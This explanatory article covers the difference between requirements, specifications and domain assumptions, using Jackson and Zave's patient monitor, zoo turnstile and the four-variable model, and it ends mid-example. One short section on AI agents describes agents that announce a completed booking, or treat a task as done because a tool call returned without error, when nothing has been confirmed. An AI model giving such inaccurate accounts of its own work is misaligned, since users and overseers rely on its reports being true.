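# Requirements and specifications in software engineering, and what their difference means for AI agents' success conditions

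## What a requirement, a specification and a domain assumption are

In software engineering, a requirement is a statement of what should be true in the world once the software is in use. A specification is a statement of how the software must behave at the points where it interacts with the world. Many practitioners use the two words interchangeably. The distinction comes mainly from Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked on requirements engineering, the study of how to find out what a system is for. On their account, a program can meet its specification and still fail the people who wanted it, because whether its behaviour produces the result they wanted nearly always depends on assumptions about the world, which can be false.

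*A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave, 2000) uses a patient monitor as its example. A hospital wants a nurse to be warned if a patient's heart stops. The developers have a microphone that picks up sound from the patient's chest and a buzzer at the nurses' station, and they program the buzzer to sound when the chest sound falls below a threshold. Nothing in the program refers to a heart or a nurse. Two assumptions connect it to what the hospital wants: a nurse is always within earshot of the buzzer, and a stopped heart lowers the chest sound far enough, and for long enough, for the program to register it.

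Suppose the patient's heart stops at night while the only nurse on the ward is two corridors away. The buzzer sounds, but nobody hears it. Or suppose a ventilator beside the bed is loud enough to keep the microphone's reading above the threshold, so when the heart stops the buzzer stays silent, as specified. In both cases the patient dies unattended, but an engineer who replayed the night's sensor readings through the program would find no bug, because the output was right at every moment.

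### The world, the machine and what they share

The machine is what the developers build. It consists of the software and the general-purpose computer that the software turns into a special-purpose one. The world is the part of reality where people want the machine to have effects. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls this the environment, the part of the world that the machine interacts with and in which people will observe and evaluate what it does. For the monitor, the environment includes the patient, the nurse, the ward and whatever is between the buzzer and the nurse's ears.

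The world and the machine can affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. The sounding of the buzzer, for example, is an event both on the ward and in the machine. In Jackson's example of a lift, switching on the motor is a single event, even if the programmer and the motor's manufacturer have different names for it. A passenger's decision to stop waiting and walk away is an event only in the world, and the position of the computer's disk heads is a state only of the machine.

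In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) treat each kind of event as controlled by whichever side initiates it, either the machine or the world, even when both share the event. Sorting the monitor's phenomena by control and visibility gives four groups.

| Phenomenon | Which side controls it | Can the machine observe it? | Can people on the ward observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
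| The patient's heartbeat; where the nurse is | World | No | Yes |
| Sound from the patient's chest | World | Yes | Yes |
| The buzzer | Machine | Yes | Yes |
| Stored sensor readings | Machine | Yes | No |

The top row holds everything the hospital cares about, and all of it is hidden from the machine. The same is usually true of other systems. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, gives the example of a door that should admit only authorised staff. Who a person is and whether they have authority to enter are facts about the world that no keypad can sense. The keypad registers a password, and the designers hope that the right person entered it.

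The boundary between the machine and the world is partly a choice. If the microphone counts as part of the machine, the chest sound is the shared phenomenon. If only the software counts, the microphone belongs to the world and the shared phenomenon is the electrical signal it sends. The engineer must then also assume that the signal tracks the sound. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, recommends including sensors in the machine at the start of a project and narrowing it to the software later, as the engineers divide up responsibilities. Jackson (2005), in *Problem frames and software engineering*, allows the engineer to treat a very reliable device, such as an attached printer, as part of the machine. However, the analysis then no longer covers failures of the devices included in the machine.

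### Requirement, specification, domain assumption

A requirement (R) is a statement of what should be true in the world, whether or not the machine can observe or control it. A specification (S) is a statement of the machine's behaviour that mentions only shared phenomena and constrains only what the machine controls. "The buzzer sounds when the chest sound falls below the threshold" is a specification, but "the buzzer sounds when the heart stops" is not, because the machine has no access to the heart and a programmer would need some knowledge of cardiology to implement it. In van Lamsweerde's account, the machine must satisfy a specification alone but helps to satisfy a requirement, generally jointly with other parts of the world.

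A domain assumption, W, is a statement the developers rely on about how the world behaves regardless of what the machine does. Jackson uses grammatical mood to distinguish it from a requirement, R. R is optative, meaning that it expresses a wish, while W is indicative, meaning that it claims a fact. Keeping the two in separate documents, or at least separate sentences, prevents readers from mistaking a requirement for a fact.

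The satisfaction argument is the argument that S and W together guarantee R. Suppose the heart of a patient on the monitor stops. By assumption, the sound from the chest then falls below the threshold and stays there. By the specification, the buzzer sounds. By assumption, a nurse is close enough to hear it, so a nurse gets the warning. Only the buzzer step concerns the machine, and it is the only step the programmers can make true by their own work. Engineers can write such an argument in formal logic and prove it, or write it in ordinary prose. A proof makes the reasoning more rigorous, but the assumptions can still be false.

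Even a traffic light, which seems almost trivially safe, depends on domain assumptions (W). In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) use the requirement that crossing traffic does not collide and the specification that crossing directions never show green together. The specification guarantees the requirement only if drivers obey the law and their cars work. The slides then invite students to make that assumption unnecessary, and propose steel walls that pop up on red, but even the walls depend on the power staying on. Designers can, and often should, replace one assumption with another that is more likely to hold, but they cannot eliminate assumptions entirely. The slides recommend judging each assumption separately by how likely it is to fail, how serious the failure would be, and whether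 it is worth building something to detect it.

Van Lamsweerde has different names for the monitor's two assumptions. "A nurse is always within earshot" is an expectation. It prescribes behaviour to people, whom the machine cannot compel, so someone has to make it true, for example by writing a staffing rule and checking that the night shift follows it. "A stopped heart lowers the chest sound for long enough" is a domain hypothesis. No rule can make it true, so the hospital can only find out whether it holds, for which patients, and beside which other equipment. A developer who only records both as "assumptions" still needs to get the first enforced and the second tested.

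Jackson also points out that W has to describe the world as it will be with the machine installed, which is not always the world the analyst observed. Before the monitor arrived, a nurse may have stayed near the beds because there was no buzzer. Once there is one, the nurse can reasonably go further away. Installing the monitor could therefore falsify an assumption drawn from careful observation of the old ward.

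An assumption can also hold in one place and fail in another. Easterbrook's password lock relies on staff remembering their passwords and keeping them secret. They may do so in an office. But in a care home where residents forget their passwords, and so share them with one another, the same lock protects nothing, even though it still meets its specification. Easterbrook therefore wants the assumptions written down as a record of where the system is fit for use.

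A statement about technology can be a requirement rather than premature design if its justification lies in the world and not only in the designer's habits. For example, "written in Java" is a legitimate requirement if the customer will have to maintain the software and employs only Java programmers. Easterbrook rejects the popular rule that requirements describe *what* and specifications or designs describe *how*, since what counts as "how" for the whole system is "what" for each of its components. Easterbrook also warns that the vocabulary is not universal. A widely used template by Suzanne and James Robertson and the 1998 IEEE standard on requirements both treat requirements as whatever the requirements specification contains. Readers who see "the system met its requirements" in an engineering document therefore have to find out which meaning the writer intended.

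### Verification and validation

Verification is checking whether the monitor's program does what the specification demands, and validation is checking whether the specification is the right one for the hospital's needs. The two are easy to confuse, and the usual mnemonic is "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. Lecture slides from UC Irvine give it alongside definitions from a 1984 article by Barry Boehm. The current IEEE standard on the subject (IEEE, 2024) likewise distinguishes conformity to the requirements of a development activity from satisfaction of the intended use and the user's needs.

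An engineer can verify the monitor on a bench by playing recordings into the microphone, some above the threshold and some below, and checking when the buzzer sounds. This needs no patient or nurse, and two engineers who run the same test on the same device should get the same answer. Validating the monitor requires facts about patients and nurses that the bench test doesn't provide. Somebody has to ask a cardiologist what a stopped heart sounds like through a chest wall, and ask the ward manager where the nurses are at night.

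Easterbrook divides verification and validation into two questions each. Verification asks whether the program satisfies S, and whether S satisfies R assuming W holds. Validation asks whether the analysts found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant facts about the world. He puts the satisfaction argument under verification, though in everyday terms it is part of judging whether the specification is any good, because once R, S and W are written in precise language, whether R follows from S and W is a matter of logic, not opinion. He adds that people usually do this step by hand, if they do it at all. On either classification, testing the program against S settles only the first of his four questions.

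Missing requirements deserve as much attention as false assumptions. The hospital requires that a nurse get a warning if the patient's heart stops. A buzzer that sounded constantly would meet this requirement as written, since a nurse would be hearing it whenever the heart stopped. The hospital also wants the buzzer to stay quiet while the patient is well, but didn't say so because it seemed too obvious. Reasoning from R, S and W can't reveal a requirement missing from R.

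That makes validation a matter of judgement. Easterbrook calls it inherently subjective, since two competent people can disagree about whether an assumption is true or what the customer really wants. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) makes a similar point about programs that AI systems write, where the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. Edsger Dijkstra, whom Jackson quotes, separated the "correctness problem" of how to build an engine that meets its specification from the "pleasantness problem" of whether such an engine is the one we would like to have. He wanted computer scientists to stick to correctness and leave pleasantness to others. But "pleasantness" understates what can be at stake, such as whether anyone comes when a patient's heart stops, and Jackson considers working out how the world behaves a central part of the engineer's job.

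### AI agents and success conditions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or an airline's booking interface, over several steps to carry out an instruction. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) distinguishes such systems from a single model call inside a larger program, which raises narrower problems. A success condition is the test, automatic or human, that decides whether the agent's task counts as done. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses the example of an agent that ends its work by announcing that it has booked a flight, and advises developers to check whether a reservation exists in the database instead of taking the announcement as proof. The check is a clear improvement, but a reservation doesn't guarantee that the traveller gets a seat. Peng (2026), in *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage*,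 classes button clicks and tool calls as shared phenomena in Jackson's sense, and an automatic success condition can refer only to such phenomena. The user's instruction is usually about something beyond them, and reaching it depends on assumptions of the same sort as the nurse within earshot, here that the airline honours the reservation, that the name on it matches the passport, and that the user meant this Friday and not the next. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, describes agents that lack even the database check and treat a task as complete because a call to another program returned without an error, when nothing has confirmed that the call changed anything.

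## 1978 to 1997: deriving a specification from a requirement

For a long time, software engineers separated requirements from design by the rule that Easterbrook rejects, under which requirements describe *what* a system does and designs describe *how*. Siddiqi (1994), in *Challenging Universal Truths of Requirements Engineering*, named it as one of two widely held beliefs that deserved a challenge. A payroll office, for example, may want its staff paid by the last Friday of the month. It can do that by sending the bank a payment file, produce the file by sorting the staff records, and sort the records by any of a dozen methods. Each step is a "how" for the step before it and a "what" for the step after it, so an analyst can't use the rule to decide which one to write down as the requirement.

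William Swartout and Robert Balzer had gone further in 1982, arguing that developers could not finish deciding what a system should do before they started on how it would do it. In their view, a specification is the part of the development that people have already fixed, and an implementation is the part they still have to do. RVS, a computing research group in Bielefeld, points out that they gave plausible reasons for this but no proof. A proof would have had to rule out every possible ordering of the work.

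The what-and-how rule also left a statement's subject matter unclear. "The system records each entry" could be about people walking through a gate or about rows in a database. Van Lamsweerde recalls that diagrams and specification languages multiplied while it stayed unclear whether their symbols stood for software objects or for things in the real world, and whether a given statement described the world or prescribed a change to it. Jackson eventually placed the "what" in the part of the world that has the problem and the "how" in the machine, according to the extracts from his 1995 book collected in Verhoeff (2003), *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*. Under this distinction, level of detail doesn't matter, and a requirement can be exact to the millisecond as long as it is about the world.

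### Modelling the real world first

While still at school, Jackson had heard of a correct program with a wrong specification. In Archives of IT's *Michael Jackson Full Interview Transcript* (2019), he recalls that his mathematics teacher, the computing pioneer Christopher Strachey, had written a program to play draughts. When the opponent was about to make a king, the program gave away its own pieces, because Strachey had treated losing a piece as no worse than letting the opponent have the king. Strachey gleefully told the class that the program worked and the specification was wrong.

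Jackson came to the distinction through business software. In the 1970s he taught a method for designing programs that read long sequences of records, and he came to think of each customer of a bank as one such sequence. In his courses, he described a bank that starts with a single customer and a computer that never switches off. The customer's account is then a program that runs for years and spends nearly all of that time waiting for the next deposit or withdrawal. When a second customer arrives, the computer has to switch between the two, so it needs somewhere to store how far each has got, and that store is the database. On this view, the processes in the computer follow the lives of people and things outside it, so an analyst has to study those lives before designing the processes.

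According to van Lamsweerde's summary, Jackson argued in a 1978 conference paper that the entities and events an analyst should consider belong to the real world around the software. In *The Jackson Development Methods*, Jackson (1992) later gave three reasons for describing the world before deciding on the system's functions, by which he meant its reports, invoices and other outputs. First, nobody can define a function intelligibly without using words for things in the world. Second, functions change much more often than the world they are about. Third, the description of the world limits the possible functions, since a system can only report on what it has information about.

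His example is a library. The analyst lists the events that matter, such as the library acquiring a book, a member joining, and a member borrowing or returning a book. These events all happen in the library, not in the computer, and the analyst describes each one informally so that people can recognise it. The analyst then works out the orders in which the events can happen. A member can borrow a book only after joining and before leaving, and only if the last thing that happened to the book was being classified or returned.

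This settles questions that a list of data fields leaves open. If the system keeps a "number of loans" for each book, one librarian may read it as loans started and another as loans completed. The analyst removes the ambiguity by stating whether the number goes up when a member borrows the book or when the member returns it. The event list also shows in advance which reports the system cannot produce. The system can report how long members keep their books, because it records the dates of borrowing and return, but not which books people read at the tables, because that event is not on the list.

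The method was less useful for describing what people wanted to change in the world. Its functions were computer outputs, such as a screen display, a payslip or a control signal. A library sends an overdue notice to get the book back, but according to Jackson's 1992 account, the method had no separate place for the book's return, only for the notice. The model inside the computer was also updated only from reports of events, so if somebody took a book without checking it out, the system would still record it as on the shelf.

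### Goals a player can check and carry out

Artificial intelligence researchers encountered a related problem while studying advice. In the card game Hearts, players try not to win tricks that contain penalty cards. It is sound advice not to lead a suit that an opponent has run out of, because that opponent can then throw penalty cards onto the trick. Mostow (1983), in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*, observed that players cannot follow this advice as given because they cannot see their opponents' hands. An earlier paper by Mostow and Hayes-Roth, *Operationalizing Heuristics*, had described such advice as well defined but not effective, meaning that a player knows exactly what it means but has no way to carry it out.

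Mostow called the conversion of such advice into an executable procedure "operationalization", and wrote an interactive program, BAR, to do it. BAR applied successive transformations to the advice, looking for sequences that might lead to something usable, and a person chose among the plans it found. Different sequences could turn the same advice into very different procedures. For example, a player might remember which opponents had failed to follow suit in earlier tricks, which would reveal some of the empty suits but miss others.

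Jackson and Zave pick out two of the goals of Mostow's work: making a condition evaluable, so that the player can find out whether it holds, and making an action achievable, so that the player can bring it about. For example, the player cannot evaluate the condition "some opponent has no clubs", and cannot simply carry out the goal "avoid taking points", because whether a card wins the trick depends on what the others play. Dietterich and Bennett report in *Varieties of Operationality* that an earlier Hearts program by Mostow replaced "avoid taking points" with "play low cards in the suit led". Any player can do that, and it tends to keep the score down, but a player who plays low throughout a particular game may still take points.

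Dietterich and Bennett also noticed an apparent paradox. If a problem solver can convert a goal into a form it can execute, it could already achieve the goal, so the conversion added nothing. They resolve this by separating the party that rewrites the goal from the party that executes the result. In software, the engineer rewrites the goal and the machine executes the result, and the engineer can use knowledge that the machine will never have. Dietterich and Bennett add that all observers would agree on what a problem solver did, but an observer has to judge whether it achieved the goal.

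*Deriving specification from requirements* (Johnson, 1988) describes a tool for the same conversion in software. An analyst used it to develop requirements into a specification through a series of formal edits. The tool applied the edits, helped the analyst choose among them, and tracked their effects. Jackson and Zave, who found Johnson's work the closest to their own in outlook, single out two of his steps. One removes what Johnson called the perfect-knowledge assumption. Analysts often begin by writing requirements as if every part of a system had complete information about the rest. For example, a rule that no train may enter an occupied stretch of track leaves out how the train would get the information that the stretch is occupied. The other step, "defining capabilities", deals with what each part can do.

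Mostow's two goals correspond to Johnson's two steps. Evaluability and the removal of perfect knowledge concern what the machine can observe, while achievability and the definition of capabilities concern what it can control. Jackson and Zave kept both ideas but objected to parts of the approach. Mostow's subject was automated problem solving, and they thought that applying his approach to software requirements would mean treating the world as no harder to change than the machine. Johnson had the analyst edit a requirement until it became a specification. Jackson and Zave wanted to keep the two separate and connect them with a third set of statements, about the world. They argued that this is more general, since it also covers a team that wants to reuse an existing specification. The separation also helps when one of the connecting statements turns out to be false, because engineers still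 have the original requirement and can see that it is now at risk.

### Five events at a turnstile

Jackson and Zave's worked example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo, with a rotating barrier, a coin slot, a lock and an electrical interface. The zoo has already chosen the mechanism, so the developers only have to write the software for the small computer that controls it. When a visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, it keeps turning by itself until it returns to where it started, gently pushing the visitor into the zoo. The lock stops visitors from pushing the barrier as far as the intermediate position.

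The analysis begins with a list of events.

| Event | How to recognise it | Which side controls it | Shared with the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | A visitor pushes the barrier to its intermediate position | World | Yes |
| Enter | A visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gains entry to the zoo | World | No |
| Coin | Somebody inserts a valid coin into the slot | World | Yes |
| Lock | The turnstile receives a locking signal | Machine | Yes |
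| Unlock | The turnstile receives an unlocking signal | Machine | Yes |

The descriptions in the second column are designations, which are informal rules for recognising in the world what a formal term stands for. Jackson and Zave insist on writing them down because otherwise people drift between taking the requirement to be about a turnstile, about admitting and excluding visitors, or about the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, the developers could reasonably recommend free entry, or advise the owners to sell the zoo for redevelopment. Once everyone has agreed on the five events, the requirement has to be about coins, pushes and entries.

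The exact wording of a designation matters. Lock is the arrival of a signal, and whether the barrier then locks depends on the mechanism. Enter requires a visitor to push the barrier all the way, so somebody who climbs the fence gets into the zoo without an Enter event. Treating Coin as a shared event assumes that the slot sends a signal for valid coins and nothing else. If the slot accepts a metal washer, the computer receives the usual signal even though no Coin event, as designated, has occurred.

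An event is useful to the machine only if the machine can also identify what kind of event it is. If the turnstile sent the same electrical pulse for a coin and for a push, both events would reach the computer, but it could not distinguish them. Jackson and Zave ignore the time a signal takes to travel along the wire. If that delay mattered, they would count the wire as part of the world, and only the events at the computer's end would be shared.

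The world controls Push because only a visitor can start one, even though the machine can prevent a Push by locking the turnstile first. The machine can neither prevent nor cause a Coin event. Jackson and Zave never let the world and the machine share control of an event. If both can start a kind of event, the analyst has to split it into two kinds.

### Facts about the turnstile and wishes about the zoo

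An English writer could use "will" and "shall" to distinguish indicative statements (facts) from optative ones (wishes). In his 1995 book, Jackson advises against this because few readers would notice the distinction. He and Zave instead use separate descriptions, with headings that identify the kind of statement in each. They also wanted to avoid having to rewrite statements when a project succeeds and its wishes become facts. For example, "Entries never exceed payments" is optative while developers are building the turnstile system and indicative once it is running.

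The turnstile analysis rests on three indicative statements, which are the domain assumptions (W):

- Push and Enter alternate, starting with Push. A visitor cannot enter without pushing, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one has entered.
- As long as Unlock and Lock signals alternate, starting with Unlock, a Push can happen only after an Unlock and before the next Lock.
- At least 750 milliseconds pass between a Push and the Enter that follows it, and at least 10 milliseconds between an Enter and the next Push.

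Somebody standing beside the turnstile could refute any of these. Two pushes with no entry between them would refute the first. All three would remain true if nobody ever came to the zoo, since they only rule things out and do not require anything to happen.

The statement about locking begins with a condition because Jackson and Zave do not know what the mechanism does if it receives two Lock signals in succession. It might ignore the second one, break, or jam. They therefore make no claim about that case and later forbid the machine to cause it. If the turnstile turns out to ignore the second signal, an analyst can add that fact without withdrawing anything.

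On the optative side, the zoo has two requirements. Nobody should enter without paying, and anyone who has paid should be allowed to enter. The zoo does not insist that payments and entries alternate, because that would be awkward for a teacher who wants to put in thirty coins and then send thirty children through. The requirement about payment is therefore a comparison of totals. If *c* is the number of Coin events so far and *e* the number of Enter events, then at all times

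*e* ≤ *c*.

The second requirement can't be left out. A turnstile that stayed locked for ever would satisfy *e* ≤ *c* perfectly.

### Three rules for a specification

Jackson and Zave treat a specification as a special kind of requirement. To qualify, a requirement must obey at least these rules:

- It mentions only events and states that the machine shares with the world.
- It constrains only what the machine controls directly, so that a programmer does not have to reason about the world to work out how to make something happen or stop it.
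- It expresses its constraints in terms of earlier events and states, so that the machine can decide what to do from what has happened so far.

The requirement *e* ≤ *c* violates all of them. It mentions Enter, which the turnstile does not report to the computer. To keep it true, the machine would have to make people insert coins or stop them from entering, but the world controls both kinds of event. It also refers to the future, because it has to hold in every interval between events, including those that have not happened yet. The inequality may well be true when the machine unlocks the turnstile, but whether it stays true depends on what the visitors do next. A programmer who had only the inequality would have to predict that.

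Jackson and Zave compare deriving a specification from a requirement to program refinement, in which a programmer starts from an abstract description of a program and removes everything that a computer cannot execute. The programmer justifies each step by how the computer and the programming language work. An analyst who refines a requirement removes everything that the machine cannot reach, and must justify each step by a fact about the world.

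### From entries to pushes

The first thing to remove is Enter. Let *p* be the number of Push events so far. Since pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, there are only two possibilities at any moment. Either everyone who has pushed has also entered, or one visitor is still on the way through. In symbols,

*p* − 1 ≤ *e* ≤ *p*.

Entries can therefore never exceed pushes. If the machine ensures that pushes never exceed coins, then *e* ≤ *p* ≤ *c*, and the zoo has what it wants. The new condition, *p* ≤ *c*, involves only Push and Coin, both of which the machine can observe.

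The specification, *p* ≤ *c*, is also stronger than the requirement. Suppose a visitor pushes the barrier without having paid, and a friend drops a coin into the slot before the barrier has come round. Entries never exceed coins, so the zoo's requirement is met. But pushes briefly exceed coins, so the specification has to forbid this sequence even though it is harmless.

No better condition is available. After a push, the barrier keeps turning by itself and the machine cannot stop it. The machine also cannot make the friend put the coin in, so if it allowed the push and the coin did not come, someone would enter without paying. It can prevent this only before the push, when it has no way to detect whether the coin will come.

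The condition *p* ≤ *c* is still not a specification, because the world controls Push and the condition covers future intervals. Jackson and Zave remove the reference to the future by rewriting the condition as an instruction for the present. Whenever pushes equal coins, the machine must prevent another push until there has been another coin. To give the machine an indirect way to prevent pushes, they use the assumption about the lock. That assumption holds only while the two signals alternate, so the specification first requires the machine to send Unlock and Lock alternately, starting with Unlock. The rest of the specification fits in a small table, where "locked" means that the machine has sent no signal yet or last sent Lock.

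| | Pushes equal coins | Coins exceed pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Locked** | Do not unlock | Unlock within 250 milliseconds |
| **Unlocked** | Lock in less than 760 milliseconds | Do not lock |

The left-hand column protects the zoo from visitors who have not paid, and the right-hand column protects paying visitors. Everything in the table refers to coins, pushes and signals that have already occurred, and the machine is required only to send or withhold a signal, so a programmer could implement the table without knowing about the zoo.

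### The two time limits

When a visitor uses up the last coin by pushing the barrier, the machine has to lock the turnstile within 760 milliseconds, before anybody else can push. The mechanism's hydraulic damping slows the barrier, so at least 750 milliseconds pass before the visitor has entered, and at least another 10 before the next push.

Many researchers would have avoided this calculation by assuming that the machine always reacts to one event before the next occurs. Jackson and Zave point out that this assumption makes it awkward to specify a machine that waits on purpose. Waiting is useful here because if another coin arrives while the turnstile is still unlocked, the machine does not need to lock it, and a party of children can walk through without the lock closing and opening between them. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that uses the delay to one that locks immediately.

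The 250 milliseconds come from the zoo's wish not to keep visitors who have paid waiting at a locked barrier for an unreasonable time. Specifying only that the machine must *eventually* unlock would not be enough, since a machine that unlocked after closing time would comply. No fact about the turnstile leads to 250 rather than 300. The figure reflects how long visitors should have to wait, so the zoo could change it without anyone altering the mechanism. The 760 milliseconds, by contrast, depend on the damping.

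Suppose a teacher arrives with two children and pays for them one at a time, while a third child, whom nobody has paid for, stands behind them. The turnstile starts locked, with all counts at zero.

| Time (ms) | Event | Coins | Pushes | Entries | What the machine must do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | Unlock by 250 |
| 200 | Unlock | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not lock |
| 2,000 | Push | 1 | 1 | 0 | Lock before 2,760 |
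| 2,500 | Coin | 2 | 1 | 0 | Not lock |
| 2,750 | Enter | 2 | 1 | 1 | Not lock |
| 3,000 | Push | 2 | 2 | 1 | Lock before 3,760 |
| 3,700 | Lock | 2 | 2 | 1 | Not unlock |
| 3,750 | Enter | 2 | 2 | 2 | Not unlock |

At 2,000 milliseconds the first child's push uses up the only coin, and the machine has to lock the turnstile within the next 760 milliseconds. It waits, and the teacher's second coin arrives, so it no longer has to lock. At 3,000 the second child uses up that coin. No other coin follows, and the machine locks at 3,700. The second child is already past the intermediate position, so that child still gets in, but the third child finds the barrier locked.

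If the machine had waited until 4,000, the third child could have pushed the barrier at 3,760 and would have entered the zoo at about 4,510. Three children would then have entered for two coins, and the programmer would have been at fault because the machine had broken its specification.

Suppose instead that the machine keeps to the times in the table but the damping has worn out, so that the barrier comes round in 300 milliseconds. The second child pushes at 3,000 and enters at 3,300, and the third child pushes at 3,310. The machine sends its Lock signal at 3,700, well within its limit, and there have again been three entries for two coins. This time the program has met its specification. A machine that locked immediately after the second push would have kept the third child out even with worn damping. Jackson and Zave prefer the waiting machine, which is more pleasant for visitors. It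 depends more heavily on the assumption about the delay, but their preference is reasonable as long as somebody maintains the hydraulics.

### Visitors who have paid

No machine could satisfy the requirement that anyone who has paid should be allowed to enter, if it is taken literally. Somebody who has paid may be stuck behind other people in the queue, find a police cordon across the entrance, or decide not to push the barrier. Jackson and Zave take the zoo to mean only that the *machine* will not prevent the person from entering.

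At first they cannot express even that formally. Their formula includes a phrase of ordinary English, to the effect that the machine will not prevent another Enter event, and they comment that many requirements are hard to formalise in terms of things the customer cares about. They can state the requirement precisely only after they bring the lock into the analysis. The precise version is the right-hand column of the earlier table. While coins exceed pushes, the machine must not lock an unlocked turnstile, and it must unlock a locked one within 250 milliseconds. Once the turnstile is unlocked, the visitor can push, and the barrier then lets the visitor through.

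Besides queues and cordons, the replacement leaves out who paid. The zoo's requirements referred to "anyone who has paid", but none of the five events identifies a person. Suppose a visitor inserts a coin, and a stranger slips in front and pushes the barrier. There has been one coin, one push and one entry, so the machine correctly locks the turnstile. The stranger has entered without paying, and the visitor who paid is still outside. Both requirements have failed as the zoo worded them, although all the inequalities hold. An attendant could quickly sort this out, which is probably good enough for a zoo. But the loss occurred when the analysts translated the requirement into counts, before they had derived anything, so checking the derivation would not reveal it. Jackson later wrote at length about what is lost when people describe an informal world in formal terms.

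In the satisfaction argument for the turnstile, the three domain assumptions and the five parts of the specification (the alternation of signals and the four entries in the table) should together imply both of the zoo's requirements. Jackson and Zave admit that their derivation is too informal to prove this, mainly because they passed quickly over the relation between Push and Enter when dealing with visitors who have paid.

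### "Four Dark Corners"

Zave and Jackson's *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) presented the general theory behind the example. The corners were four areas where they thought the foundations of the subject were weak or obscure: how formal terms connect to reality, how to keep implementation decisions out of requirements, which side controls an action, and what part knowledge of the world plays in refinement. Zave recalls that several of these questions puzzled her and Jackson when they began working together, and that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood them better. She describes the paper's examples as small and fragmentary, and refers readers who want a complete one to the turnstile.

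A requirements document has implementation bias if it commits the programmers to decisions that make no difference to the customer. The what-and-how rule was supposed to prevent this, and analysts who followed it tried to describe the system more abstractly. Zave and Jackson proposed leaving out the inside of the machine altogether. On their account, every description in requirements engineering should describe the environment, including the specification, which describes what somebody outside could observe at the machine's edge.

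The turnstile specification, for example, refers to the number of coins and the number of pushes, which are facts about what has happened at the gate rather than variables in the program. A programmer can store only the difference between them, since the specification depends on nothing else. The sentence "the program keeps a coin counter and subtracts one at each push" would be biased, because it rules out other programs that no visitor could tell apart from this one.

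Information about control is necessary for a similar reason. "There is a Coin before every Push" and "there is an Unlock before every Push" have the same form, and a programmer cannot tell from their wording which of these events the machine is supposed to produce. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that takes its definitions from the 1997 paper, treats a machine-controlled action as an action in the environment that the environment does not start and that people intend the machine to perform once it is connected. An analyst can therefore record whether the environment or the machine will control each action before any machine exists, and without describing the machine's internals.

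The paper also proposed a criterion for when requirements work is finished. The customer must have accepted each requirement, and accepted the full set as a complete statement of what the project is for. Someone must have checked that each domain assumption is true. The specification must satisfy the three rules. Finally, someone must have proved that the specification and the assumptions are consistent with each other and that together they imply the requirements.

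The what-and-how rule gave analysts no such stopping point, because they could always turn a "how" into the next "what". Under the 1997 criterion, they can stop refining once the description mentions nothing the machine cannot observe and requires nothing it cannot do. By that standard, the 1995 turnstile example was nearly finished, but its proof was only sketched. A logician could complete the proof, but finding out whether 750 milliseconds really pass between a push and an entry would require measurements at the zoo.

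## 1995 to 2000: what must be proved, and how a proof can be empty

Without the consistency proof in Zave and Jackson's 1997 criterion, the proof of the requirements could be empty, because a contradiction logically implies every statement, including any requirement. In 2000, Jackson, Zave and two co-authors worked out how much consistency the argument needs. They also found a gap in a model that engineers had used since the 1970s.

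### The four-variable model

Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, wanted software documents to be as exact as the documents other engineers use for calculations. Their four-variable model grew out of work on the US Navy's A-7 aircraft. Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2015), in *Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model*, describe its later use in the avionics of the C-130J military aircraft and in the shutdown systems of the Darlington nuclear power plant in Ontario.

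The monitored variables (*m*) are the quantities in the world that users want the system to measure, and the controlled variables (*c*) are those it is meant to influence. The input variables (*i*) and output variables (*o*) are the contents of the computer's input and output registers. Each letter stands for the variables' values over time, so engineers can express delays and deadlines in ordinary mathematics. Five relations connect the variables.

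| Relation | Connects | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | *m* and *c* | What nature and existing equipment allow |
| REQ | *m* and *c* | What the system should permit |
| IN | *m* and *i* | How the sensors and other input devices behave |
| SOF | *i* and *o* | How the software behaves |
| OUT | *o* and *c* | How the output devices behave |

REQ corresponds to the requirement R, while NAT, IN and OUT together serve as W. Parnas and Madey use relations instead of functions mainly because real devices are imprecise, so the same temperature can produce slightly different readings. They also advise writing REQ in terms of the quantities users care about, even if the system has to infer them from others it can measure.

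The model comes with three proof obligations:

- REQ must be feasible. For every *m* that NAT allows, there must be at least one *c* that both NAT and REQ allow.
- The input devices must produce some reading for every *m* that NAT allows.
- The software must be acceptable, meaning that any values of the four variables that satisfy the other four relations also satisfy REQ. In symbols, NAT ∧ IN ∧ SOF ∧ OUT ⇒ REQ.

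Parnas and Madey noticed that the last condition puts no limit on the software whenever NAT, IN or OUT is false. They thought this was right, because if a relation describing a device doesn't hold, the device is broken and nobody can expect the software to meet the requirement. They suggested writing additional, weaker relations to define what the system should still do when a part is broken.

### A missing minus sign

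*A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000), the paper with the patient monitor, gives a case in which no device is broken and the condition still fails to exclude impossible software. Nature always keeps *c* positive and *m* negative, but the input devices, software and output devices together force *c*(*t* + 3) = *m*(*t*).

One example is an imaginary heating system at a polar station. The outdoor temperature *m* is always below zero, and the flow of hot water *c* is always above zero because the pump never stops completely. The flow, in litres per minute, must equal the number of degrees below zero three seconds earlier, so REQ is *c*(*t* + 3) = −*m*(*t*). The sensor, the software and the pump each take one second to pass on a value. The programmer was supposed to reverse the sign but forgot.

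Suppose the temperature is −18 at time 0. The input register holds −18 at time 1, the software writes −18 to the output register at time 2, and according to OUT the flow at time 3 is −18 litres per minute. But according to NAT, the flow is positive.

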